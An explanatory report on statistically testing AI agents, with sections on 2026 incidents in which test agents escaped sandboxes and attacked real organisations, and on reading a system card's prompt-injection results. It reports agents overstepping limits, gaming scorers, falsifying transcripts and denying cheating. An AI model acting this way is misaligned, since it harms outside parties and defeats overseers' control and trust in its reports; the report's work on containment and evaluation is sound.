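| Change of delivery address | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | No |
| **Share right** | **80%** | **80%** | **80%** | **80%** | **20%** |

The average drop is zero, so the agent gets a perfect 1 for every kind of robustness. But only one task in five is one it handles correctly in every wording. The shop can use the average to predict how many requests will go wrong if customers start to write differently, but it needs the share of tasks handled correctly in every wording to know how many kinds of request it can rely on the agent to handle.

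That share falls with every version the team adds, so a report has to state how many there were. It also falls if the agent is erratic. An agent with an 80% chance of getting each task right, whatever the wording, would get all four versions right in only 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%, of tasks. To separate the two causes, the team should also run the original wording four times. If the agent gets 41% of tasks right in all four runs but only 20% right in all four versions, the changes in wording probably hurt its performance beyond ordinary variation.

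Comparing the versions task by task also makes a small drop easier to detect. Out of 200 tasks, an agent might get 160 right in both the original and the reworded version, 20 wrong in both, 15 right only in the original and 5 right only when reworded. Its success rate then falls from 87.5% to 82.5%. If the team treats the two results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, and the five-point drop could easily be chance. A paired calculation relies on the 20 tasks whose result changed, because the other 180 don't show whether rewording helps or hurts. This gives a standard error of 2.2 points, so the drop is unlikely to be chance.

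### Two agents that both average 90%

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns that two models with identical accuracy can fail in very different ways. For example, one agent might always solve the same 90 out of 100 tasks and always fail the other ten, while another has a 90% chance of solving each task on every attempt. Both average 90% accuracy, but running the same tasks repeatedly reveals the difference.

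| Runs of each task | Steady: solved in every run | Erratic: solved in every run | Steady: solved at least once | Erratic: solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 90% | 99% |
| 4 | 90% | 66% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 8 | 90% | 43% | 90% | Almost 100% |

The erratic agent's chance of solving a task in all eight runs is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43%. Researchers call the share of tasks solved in all *k* runs pass^*k*, whereas pass@*k* requires only one success. A developer who advertises pass@8 could describe the erratic agent as almost perfect, although it would fail more than half of its tasks at least once in eight attempts.

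The steady agent is usually easier to manage. If its ten failures all involve bookings in two currencies, the company can send such bookings to staff. This works only if the failures share a feature the company can recognise in a new request. The erratic agent could be the better choice for writing software, where automatic tests can reject a bad attempt and the agent can try again. It would be a poor choice for refunds, because each attempt might pay out money.

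The average success rate is not enough to calculate pass^*k*. Raising the steady agent's 90% to the eighth power gives 43%, but its true pass^8 is 90%. The team has to measure the success rate on each task separately, with enough runs per task. If it ran the erratic agent five times per task and raised each task's observed success rate to the eighth power, it would get about 65% on average instead of the true 43%, because the agent would succeed in all five runs on many tasks by luck.

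To measure pass^8, the team should therefore run each task at least eight times. If a task has nine successes in ten runs, the team can calculate the share of possible eight-run groups that contain no failure. Of the 45 possible groups, nine leave out the failed run, so the estimate for that task is 9/45, or 20%. Averaging these estimates over many tasks gives the correct 43% for the erratic agent.

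Eight runs in one afternoon may also give a narrower range of results than customers will see over a year, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals.

### The given questions and the wider set

Repeated runs make a success rate more precise, but how much more depends on what the rate is supposed to describe. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the fixed questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the test could have included. A company that tests its agent on 100 past requests usually cares about the requests it will get next month, so it wants generalized accuracy.

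The uncertainty in generalized accuracy has two sources. The team may have picked unusually easy or hard questions, and the agent may have been lucky or unlucky on the day. For *n* questions with *k* runs each, the standard error of the average is

√(*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*))

*B* is the variance between questions, which comes from differences in the agent's chance of success on each. *W* is the variance within a question, which comes from differences between runs. For benchmark accuracy, the term *B*/*n* disappears because the questions are fixed. More runs increase *k*, which shrinks only the second term, so the team needs more questions to shrink *B*/*n*.

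The steady and erratic agents are the two extremes. The steady agent's variance (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09) is entirely between questions, while the erratic agent's is entirely within them. The table shows the resulting margins of error at 95% confidence, in percentage points.

| | The 100 given tasks, one run | The 100 given tasks, eight runs | The wider set, one run | The wider set, eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
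| Steady agent | 0 | 0 | ±5.9 | ±5.9 |
| Erratic agent | ±5.9 | ±2.1 | ±5.9 | ±2.1 |

Running the steady agent eight times on the same 100 tasks produces 800 results, but the team learns no more about next month's requests than it did from the first 100. If the team treated the results as coming from 800 separate tasks, it would report a margin of error of ±2.1 points instead of the correct ±5.9.

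Most agents are somewhere in between. If two thirds of the variance is between tasks, even an unlimited number of runs would narrow the margin of error for the wider set of tasks only from ±5.9 to ±4.8 points. Running 150 tasks once each would achieve the same. Adding new tasks is therefore usually the better way to predict an agent's overall success rate, but measuring its consistency requires repeated runs.

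By the same calculation, an agent's 80% success rate on 26 τ-bench tasks, with five runs each, has a margin of error of about 7 to 15 points as an estimate of its success rate on similar tasks, depending on how much its results vary between tasks. A five-point gap between two agents on τ-bench is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. When a buyer reads that one model beats another on a well-known test, the result may be real for those questions but too uncertain to predict which model would do better on similar ones. The summary also says that evaluators often make the margin of error for benchmark accuracy too wide by dividing the standard deviation of the results by √*n*, a method that is valid for generalized accuracy.

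### What the mixed models showed

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models. A mixed model estimates an overall average and how far each group deviates from it. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* gives an example from defence testing, where such a model can account for differences between test days and still support conclusions about other days. In an AI benchmark, the groups are the questions, which vary in difficulty around the average.

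In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds that a language model answers a question correctly equals the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 2.2 has a 90% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (set at 0) and about a 55% chance on a question with a difficulty of 2. The analysis estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so it uses every model's results to estimate how hard each question is.

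One of the benchmarks was GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to those from plain averages, with narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy. They also showed that the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 language models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. A validation team that sorts its test cases into "easy" and "hard" by its own judgement could likewise misjudge which ones are hard for the model.

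On BIG-Bench Hard, the language models averaged about 83% on two tasks. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the fallacies, the models' results on the penguin task were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more between questions. The models were therefore closer to the steady agent on the penguin questions and closer to the erratic one on the fallacies. Repeating each question more times would improve the precision of the score more for the fallacies, while adding questions would help more for the penguins. Keller and colleagues made similar comparisons between languages on the third benchmark, Global-MMLU Lite.

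### The price in assumptions

The narrower margins come partly from additional assumptions. A typical mixed model assumes that the questions' difficulties follow a bell curve, and its simplest form also assumes that a question hard for one language model is equally hard for the others. The steady agent's tasks would violate the first assumption because they form two groups, those it always solves and those it never solves. A question about Singapore's tax law could violate the second if only one of the language models had learned the subject. If the assumptions are badly wrong, the analysis may report a narrow margin around a misleading figure.

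NIST acknowledges that mixed models need more assumptions than plain averages and claims the advantage only for models that are "well specified". It adds that the method offers some ways to check these assumptions, which can also reveal faults in the benchmark. The checks need enough data, though. Keller and colleagues had results from 22 language models, but a company with one agent and 26 tasks could hardly tell whether a distribution was normal.

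Any estimate of generalized accuracy, including a plain average, depends on the test questions being a fair sample of the wider set. The 26 τ-bench tasks are the ones without known errors, and the errors may have been more common in complicated requests. If so, the remaining tasks are too easy, and neither method would correct for this.

Treating related test items as independent can also distort results. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has developed its own statistical framework for such data, warns that evaluators often ignore how repeated runs are grouped by question and questions by subject area, and so over- or underestimate what a system can do. Suppose the shoe shop writes 20 tasks and rewords each one four times, which gives it 100 prompts but only 20 independent tasks. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time and always either passes or fails all five versions of a task, the margin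 of error is about ±13 percentage points. Counting the prompts as 100 separate tasks would give ±5.9.

A small team can avoid most of these errors without a mixed model. It can average all the runs and rewordings of each task into one score, then divide the standard deviation of the 20 scores by √20. This margin will be wider than a good mixed model's and only approximate with so few tasks, but the team doesn't need to know how difficulty is distributed.

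## Agent tests that reached real systems in 2026

Repeated runs show how often an agent fails at its task, but each run also gives it another chance to act outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), all experienced testers, discovered that their agents had acted against real people and organisations. All three were measuring how well agents could attack computer systems, and had switched off safeguards that normally block such work.

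Few companies run tests like these, but the most serious case had a precursor in much more ordinary work. In May, an agent in training at OpenAI had to complete a spreadsheet using online files, but it had no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agent tried to reach the files by breaking through an internal service. A refund agent that can't find a customer's order might also start searching systems it has no permission to access.

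| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Measure how well two models could exploit software flaws | Measure how well models could break into fictional companies' networks | Compare a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models |
| Assumption that failed | Agents without direct internet access had no other way out | The outside partner's test machines had no internet access | Agents would use the open internet only to download tools |
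| Result | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | Agents breached three organisations in six of 141,006 runs | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs |
| Discovery | Alert about activity inside OpenAI, six days after the attack ended | Review of past runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Alert about data leaving a test system |
| Main changes | Two separate layers of network isolation; monitoring of agents' reasoning; a rule for pausing tests | Closer monitoring of test runs; stricter checks on outside partners | Tighter limits on internet access; live monitoring; checks that tasks are solvable |

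### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal service. That service had undiscovered flaws, and the agents used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

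OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the shared service, and that about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the numbers are approximate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the numbers do not depend only on OpenAI's account of its own failure.

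The two reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, storing the answers more securely would not have removed the reason for the attack.

Both reports identify impossible tasks as part of the cause. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and some of those probably have no solution. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages.

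OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but said there was no need to stop it. The shared service broke down on 4 July, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

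The staff who handled the June alarm had already identified its source, but they needed a rule to stop the test if an agent was outside its permitted area. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. It expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI also says that its new monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

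### The connection nobody had checked

Anthropic's tests were also break-in exercises with a hidden flag, on machines run by a partner company, Irregular. The machines were online, although the instructions given to the model, Claude, described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the discrepancy to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

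In the most serious incident, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company, it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the last, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

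Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and halted all its cyber tests the same day. It found the three incidents by the next day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months.

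Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had false information about where they were. This is a fair description of how the incidents began, but it fits less well with how one of them continued. In all four runs against the company with the matching name, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued each time. Anthropic suggests newer models may respond better, since only the newest one stopped, but rightly warns that three uncontrolled incidents are too few to establish this.

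### Internet access by design

No agent escaped at AISI, which had deliberately given its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it too. According to OpenAI, whose model was among those tested, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions between 25 and 28 July that went outside the test's limits. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

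Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Out-of-bounds actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). The comparison is weaker than it looks because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from a single line of activity.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without leaving the permitted area. AISI now checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

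AISI's security staff noticed the unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. But nobody was watching the agents as they worked, so the alert came from general network monitoring about three days after the first unsanctioned action.

### What an agent test plan must specify

The rules of ordinary red teaming, such as written permission and an emergency contact, also apply to agent tests. The July incidents suggest adding more. A test plan for the shoe shop's refund agent might look like this (the details are invented).

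| Part of the plan | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Test copies of the order database, payment system and policy pages; nothing else, even if the agent can reach it |
| Permitted actions | Look up the current customer's order, verify identity, issue a refund, refer the case to staff |
| Isolation | Before each series of runs, an engineer tries to reach the live payment system and an outside website from the test copy; every attempt must fail |
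| Credentials | Dummy passwords that work only in the test copy, with a new set for each run |
| Solvable tasks | An employee completes each task using only the permitted actions |
| Live monitoring | Automatic alerts for any action or connection not on the lists; a named person on call |
| Stop rule | Any connection outside the copy ends all runs automatically; any other alert pauses them after 30 minutes unless the person on call shows that it is false |
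| Restart | Only after the team has found the cause, repaired it and repeated the isolation check |
| Log review | A separate system records every action; software searches all runs, and people read the flagged ones and a random sample |
| Notice | Contact details for the payment supplier and other outside parties; notice on the day of discovery |

The isolation check would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because one attempt to open an outside website would have revealed the connection. It might not have helped OpenAI, whose sandboxes lacked direct access. The engineer also has to list every service the agent can reach and find out what those services can reach. Even then, a service may have a flaw that nobody knows about, which is why OpenAI is adding a second, independent layer. Two barriers that each fail in 1% of tests, for unrelated reasons, fail together in only 0.01%,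 but the second adds little protection if both depend on the same administrator's password.

Dummy credentials limit what an agent can do with the access its testers give it. If each run has its own set, testers can also tell which run caused a problem. Many of OpenAI's test runs had shared one set. Dummy credentials don't protect against real passwords that an agent finds elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did on the internet, so tests also need isolation.

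Reading a sample of the logs is likely to miss rare violations. If Anthropic had read 1,000 randomly chosen runs out of its 141,006, it would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six bad ones. A small company could automatically search all its logs for simple signs, such as an unfamiliar web address or an order number that doesn't belong to the customer.

The stop rule will sometimes interrupt a harmless test, which for a refund agent usually means an hour's delay. OpenAI took the alternative in June, when it decided to let its run continue. Under the 30-minute limit, whoever wants to continue a test must justify doing so.

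### Realism against containment

Each of these limits makes the test less like real use. For example, testers can't observe what an agent would do on the internet if it has no access. Testers measuring a model's maximum capabilities also switch off its safeguards, which makes containment more important just as it becomes harder.

A company validating a product can avoid part of this conflict by leaving the safeguards on, because it needs to know how the finished application behaves. After the incident, OpenAI repeated its test with the standard instructions and software of its coding product, Codex. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its level in the research set-up. OpenAI has an interest in this result, and no outsider has confirmed it. If it holds, testing the bare model greatly overstates how often customers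 would see such behaviour, but the model also depends on the added instructions and software to behave well.

Another solution is to simulate the outside world. AISI did this before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, to test whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others will install (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026). A second language model, usually Claude Opus 5, generated the responses to GPT-6 Astra's actions, so an attempted attack on a public website produced only text. Most runs began with a summary of earlier work, as if the agent were already deep into a long task, so the testers could study late-stage behaviour without running the whole task. When GPT-6 Astra noticed a mistake in the simulation, the second model rewrote the response.

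According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack outside its permitted area in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Stricter instructions limiting the permitted area to listed local systems did not entirely stop the attacks.

AISI had switched off the safeguards designed to block such attacks, and it drew on earlier incidents to design the test. The scenarios were therefore likely to provoke the behaviour, and the percentages do not predict how often it would occur in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more useful than the 29.2% figure. The main weakness of that comparison is that a model may act differently if it recognises a simulation, and a newer model may be better at recognising one. AISI also warns that simulations based on past incidents can miss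 new kinds of failure.

Testing agents on a real but closed network avoids invented responses. AISI did this with Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and published the results in December. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the institute kept internet access off throughout. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed.

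The containment worked, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the network settings gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The results therefore show what the models could do from inside the network, but not whether they could have got in from outside. Checking the set-up before the run protects the validity of the test as well as the outside world.

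### Scoring the result and the path

ExploitGym accepted a flag as proof of success, but the agents had read a description of the benchmark and expected the scorer to check how they obtained it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce valid flags without doing the tasks, and they could have submitted those. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face largely to get around the check they expected.

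A test that scores only the result would have recorded those flags as successes, and anyone reading the score would have concluded that the models could exploit software that may be impossible to exploit. The mistake also matters for ordinary agents. For example, the shoe shop might run 100 refund tasks and get these invented results.

| | Agent stayed within the rules | Agent broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
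| Refund correct | 70 | 15 |
| Refund wrong or missing | 12 | 3 |

The success rate is 85% if the shop looks only at the refunds, and 70% if it also counts a broken rule as a failure. If the shop leaves out the 18 runs with a broken rule, on the grounds that they were not fair attempts, the rate is 70 out of 82, which is 85% again, and the score no longer reflects the bad behaviour.

Leaving out such runs is especially misleading if agents cheat more on hard tasks, because the remaining tasks are then easier than the full set. OpenAI found signs of this in ExploitGym, where agents could be more likely to join the message board and the attacks when their tasks were harder. A team deciding whether to use an agent should count any forbidden action as a failure and separately report the share of runs that contained one (18% here).

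METR's June 2026 estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied widely depending on how METR counted cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure. Other ways of counting it gave 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR did not consider the figures robust.

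AISI defines cheating as any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). By that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs in AISI's cyber tests and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Every model tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. Testers can apply this definition only if they have listed what is out of scope, which is not always obvious. OpenAI points out that users often want an agent to find shortcuts.

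Scoring the path therefore means checking that the agent followed the safeguards, such as the identity check before a refund, without prescribing every step. If the agent takes an unexpected but harmless shortcut, the team can add it to the permitted actions for the next test.

Testers also need a reliable record of the steps the agent took. Models in AISI's tests often failed to admit cheating when questioned afterwards, so the agent's own account is poor evidence. METR also found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, where agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors see, but a team should still record actions from outside the agent's environment, for example in the database and the payment system, and compare those records with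 the transcript.

### How two published guides compare

The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, published in 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, groups agent tests into 12 kinds of threat. Several cover problems later seen in the July incidents. One set of tests checks whether an agent can exceed its limits without alerting the person or system meant to oversee it. Others check how far damage spreads from one compromised agent, whether agents can exploit each other's trust, and whether investigators can trace an action to its source.

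The guide focuses mainly on attackers who manipulate the agent. The agents in July went outside their permitted limits while pursuing the tasks their testers had set, without any outsider manipulating them. A team that uses the guide should therefore repeat some of its tests with no attacker and a task that is very hard or has a missing file. The shoe shop could test its agent by requesting a refund for an order that isn't in the database and checking that the agent refers the customer to staff.

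Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which IMDA released in January 2026, is broader and addresses organisations that use agents. It advises them to restrict an agent's tools and access in advance, keep people accountable for what it does, test and monitor it, and tell users what they are responsible for. The restrictions match the lists of permitted targets and actions in the test plan. They also make testing easier, because an agent with four tools has fewer ways to go wrong than one with unrestricted access to a computer.

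The framework also recommends human approval for important actions, such as irreversible ones. AISI's simulated test exposed a weakness in this safeguard. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A tester should check what happens when nobody answers. For example, the payment tool should block a large refund until it receives an approval that only an employee can give.

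IMDA has also promised guidelines on testing agents, but it is unclear whether it has published them. Its Starter Kit is for text applications, though a team can borrow the idea of a hard gate and fail any agent that takes a single forbidden action. Even if an agent takes no forbidden actions in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 1% by the rule of three. For an agent that handles 10,000 refunds a month, that would mean 100 forbidden actions a month.

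## The Claude Opus 5.5 system card, read against NIST's draft reporting practices

A company that rents a language model can start from the supplier's own test results. If the shoe shop wanted to run its refund chatbot on Claude Opus 5.5, it could read Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with the model on 22 September. The card covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the model's behaviour as an agent. How far the shop can rely on the card depends on how fully the card describes the tests. NIST has drafted guidance on what such a description should contain.

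### What NIST asks an evaluator to state

NIST released the draft, known as AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, describes the practices as voluntary and limited to automated benchmarks. NIST wrote them mainly for technical staff but expects people who read test reports to benefit too. The draft has three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. For someone reading a report, the practices can be summarised as six things to look for (the examples are invented).

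| What the report should state | Example for the refund chatbot |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether the chatbot may answer customers without a staff check |
| What the score measures | The share of refund questions answered in line with the policy |
| System and settings | Model version, system prompt, reasoning effort, tools, safeguards on or off, test dates |
| Scoring | A rule checks amounts and dates; an LLM judge checks the rest; one run per question |
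| Uncertainty | 188 of 200 right (94%), with a 95% confidence interval of 90% to 97% |
| Limits | Refund questions in English; no evidence on exchanges or hostile users |

Evaluators often leave out the last two. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising a result beyond the test's intended scope. The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions, and it treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. With results for each question, a reader could see whether the 12 wrong answers in the example all concerned sale shoes.

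### More detail for outside evaluators

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore and the EU. The document is for third-party evaluators and is more specific than the draft about elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to find out what a model can do.

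An evaluator who rewrites the prompt until the score rises, then reports that score, has fitted the prompt to the test. The network therefore recommends three separate sets of questions: two to five for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. It calls the percentages a rule of thumb. Splitting the questions makes the final score less precise. Out of 200 questions, only about 46 might remain for the final test, where a score of 90% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 4 for all 200. A team validating a finished chatbot has little left to tune, so it should keep most of its questions for the final test.

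The network also asks for details a buyer might not think of, such as which company's servers ran the model. Two providers can offer the same model with different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save money. Evaluators should keep the LLM judge's logs as well as the model's. The document doesn't cover red teaming or the interpretation of results, and it refers evaluators to other guides for the special problems of testing agents.

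NIST's second draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), describes a four-stage method that begins with the organisation's objectives and builds a test to suit them. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In the finished assessment, "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. If the shoe shop's objective was to pay no forbidden refunds, an event might be a session with doctored receipts, and a tool might be a script that compares the payment record with the policy. This method probably suits a whole application better than AI 800-2 does, because a benchmark can supply only part of the evidence. The comment period for AI 200-2 ran until 6 October 2026.

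### Objections to the NIST draft

Civil rights groups think AI 800-2 gives too little guidance on what to measure. In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), submitted with 17 other organisations, the National Fair Housing Alliance applied the draft to language models that recommend homes to buyers. It tested for racial steering, which means directing buyers to different areas according to their race. It concluded that even a well-run evaluation can miss the worst harms if detecting discrimination isn't one of its objectives.

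The groups want evaluators in high-stakes fields to test for both disparate treatment and disparate impact. A perturbation test can reveal disparate treatment, such as different answers to identical requests from customers whose names suggest different ethnic origins. Disparate impact is harder to spot. If the chatbot misunderstood customers whose first language wasn't English, it might refuse more of their valid refund requests even though nobody's origin appeared in the conversation, and only parity testing would reveal this.

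People who checked the raw data from NFHA's housing test found hallucinations and broken prompt templates that the automated scorer had missed. NFHA also warns in its letter that evaluators need a plan for replacing the judge model, because its supplier may withdraw it, which would break the test.

Several of the groups' proposals are requirements, which a voluntary guide to one kind of test can't impose. But NIST could easily add discrimination to its list of objectives, where the people who choose what to measure would see it.

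The Princeton researchers object that the draft focuses on capability. It presents the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want reliability to be a separate design principle, alongside comparability, realism, cost control and getting the best performance from the model. Reports would then include the worst outcomes and how much each task's result varied between runs. They would also state whether the system assists a person or acts alone, since 90% accuracy might be enough for an assistant but not for an unsupervised agent.

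They also want NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating an agent's safety. In transcripts of simulated airline customer service, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which final accuracy scores alone would not have shown. The draft already mentions worst-case behaviour and robustness, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. But the researchers are right that an average is not enough to evaluate an agent that handles refunds.

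### Factuality in the Opus 5.5 card

The card's executive summary opens with gains in coding, computer use, mathematical and scientific reasoning, and long professional tasks, but not in factual accuracy. The safeguards paragraph covers Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity, and describes Opus 5.5 as broadly comparable to its predecessor, Opus 5. Safeguards tests of this kind would not catch a polite answer that gives the wrong return deadline, because the answer breaks no usage policy.

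According to the same paragraph, Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on election integrity, "but within the margin of error". This caveat helps readers avoid reading anything into the difference. A buyer reading only the summary would still have to look up both scores, the size of the margin and the number of prompts to check the statement.

Customers' figures need the same caution. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes the chief information officer of Deloitte Consulting as saying that the model caught 72% of known bugs in code reviews at its lowest effort setting, compared with 56% for Opus 5 at high effort. He didn't give the number of bugs. The gap would be about 1.7 standard errors with 50 bugs, and so could be chance, but more than five standard errors with 500.

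Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports a result that is easier to check. Anthropic asked the model to cut the loading times of every page of a web app, and it succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 99.9%. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes performance on the given tasks from performance on a wider set. All 40 attempts apparently concerned one app, so they can't establish how well the model would do on others.

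To get a factuality figure, an outsider can run a public benchmark such as SimpleQA Verified on the model, which is available to developers as claude-opus-5-5. The tester should record the effort setting, because users can adjust how much the model reasons but can't turn reasoning off. The result would show how well the model recalls facts, but not whether it applies the shoe shop's return policy.

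### Prompt injection

Opus 5.5 performed "similarly or better" than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. The shop can infer that the newer model is probably no worse a choice, but not how often an attack would succeed. According to the summary, Opus 5.5 is also more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings. Of the models compared in Anthropic's agent tests, it refused the smallest share of malicious requests and helped with the largest share of harmless and dual-use security tasks.

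Results for Opus 5 are a rough starting point. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

Neither figure shows that the problem is solved. By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 independent scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. The Gray Swan result applies to an attacker who stops after 15 attempts. A buyer would need the results for each scenario to judge how much more attempts would raise that figure.

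An outsider would also have trouble repeating the agent tests. Anthropic ran them in its coding product and in computer-use settings without the additional safeguards it applies in production, which was a sensible way to examine the model itself. An outsider attacking the released product would face those safeguards, including a new filter that checks a coding agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The outsider would probably measure a lower attack success rate, but that would not show that Anthropic's figure was wrong.

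Another obstacle is a measure to prevent copying of the model. Help Net Security reports that developers who opened their accounts on or after 31 August 2026 can't edit Claude's earlier context. Starting a run from an altered conversation is a convenient way to study what happens late in a long task, but new testers may be unable to do this.

### Outside testing is not always red teaming

Anthropic names METR and Frontier Design among the organisations that tested the model before release. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access and used five tasks. It wanted to find out whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. One task was a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly.

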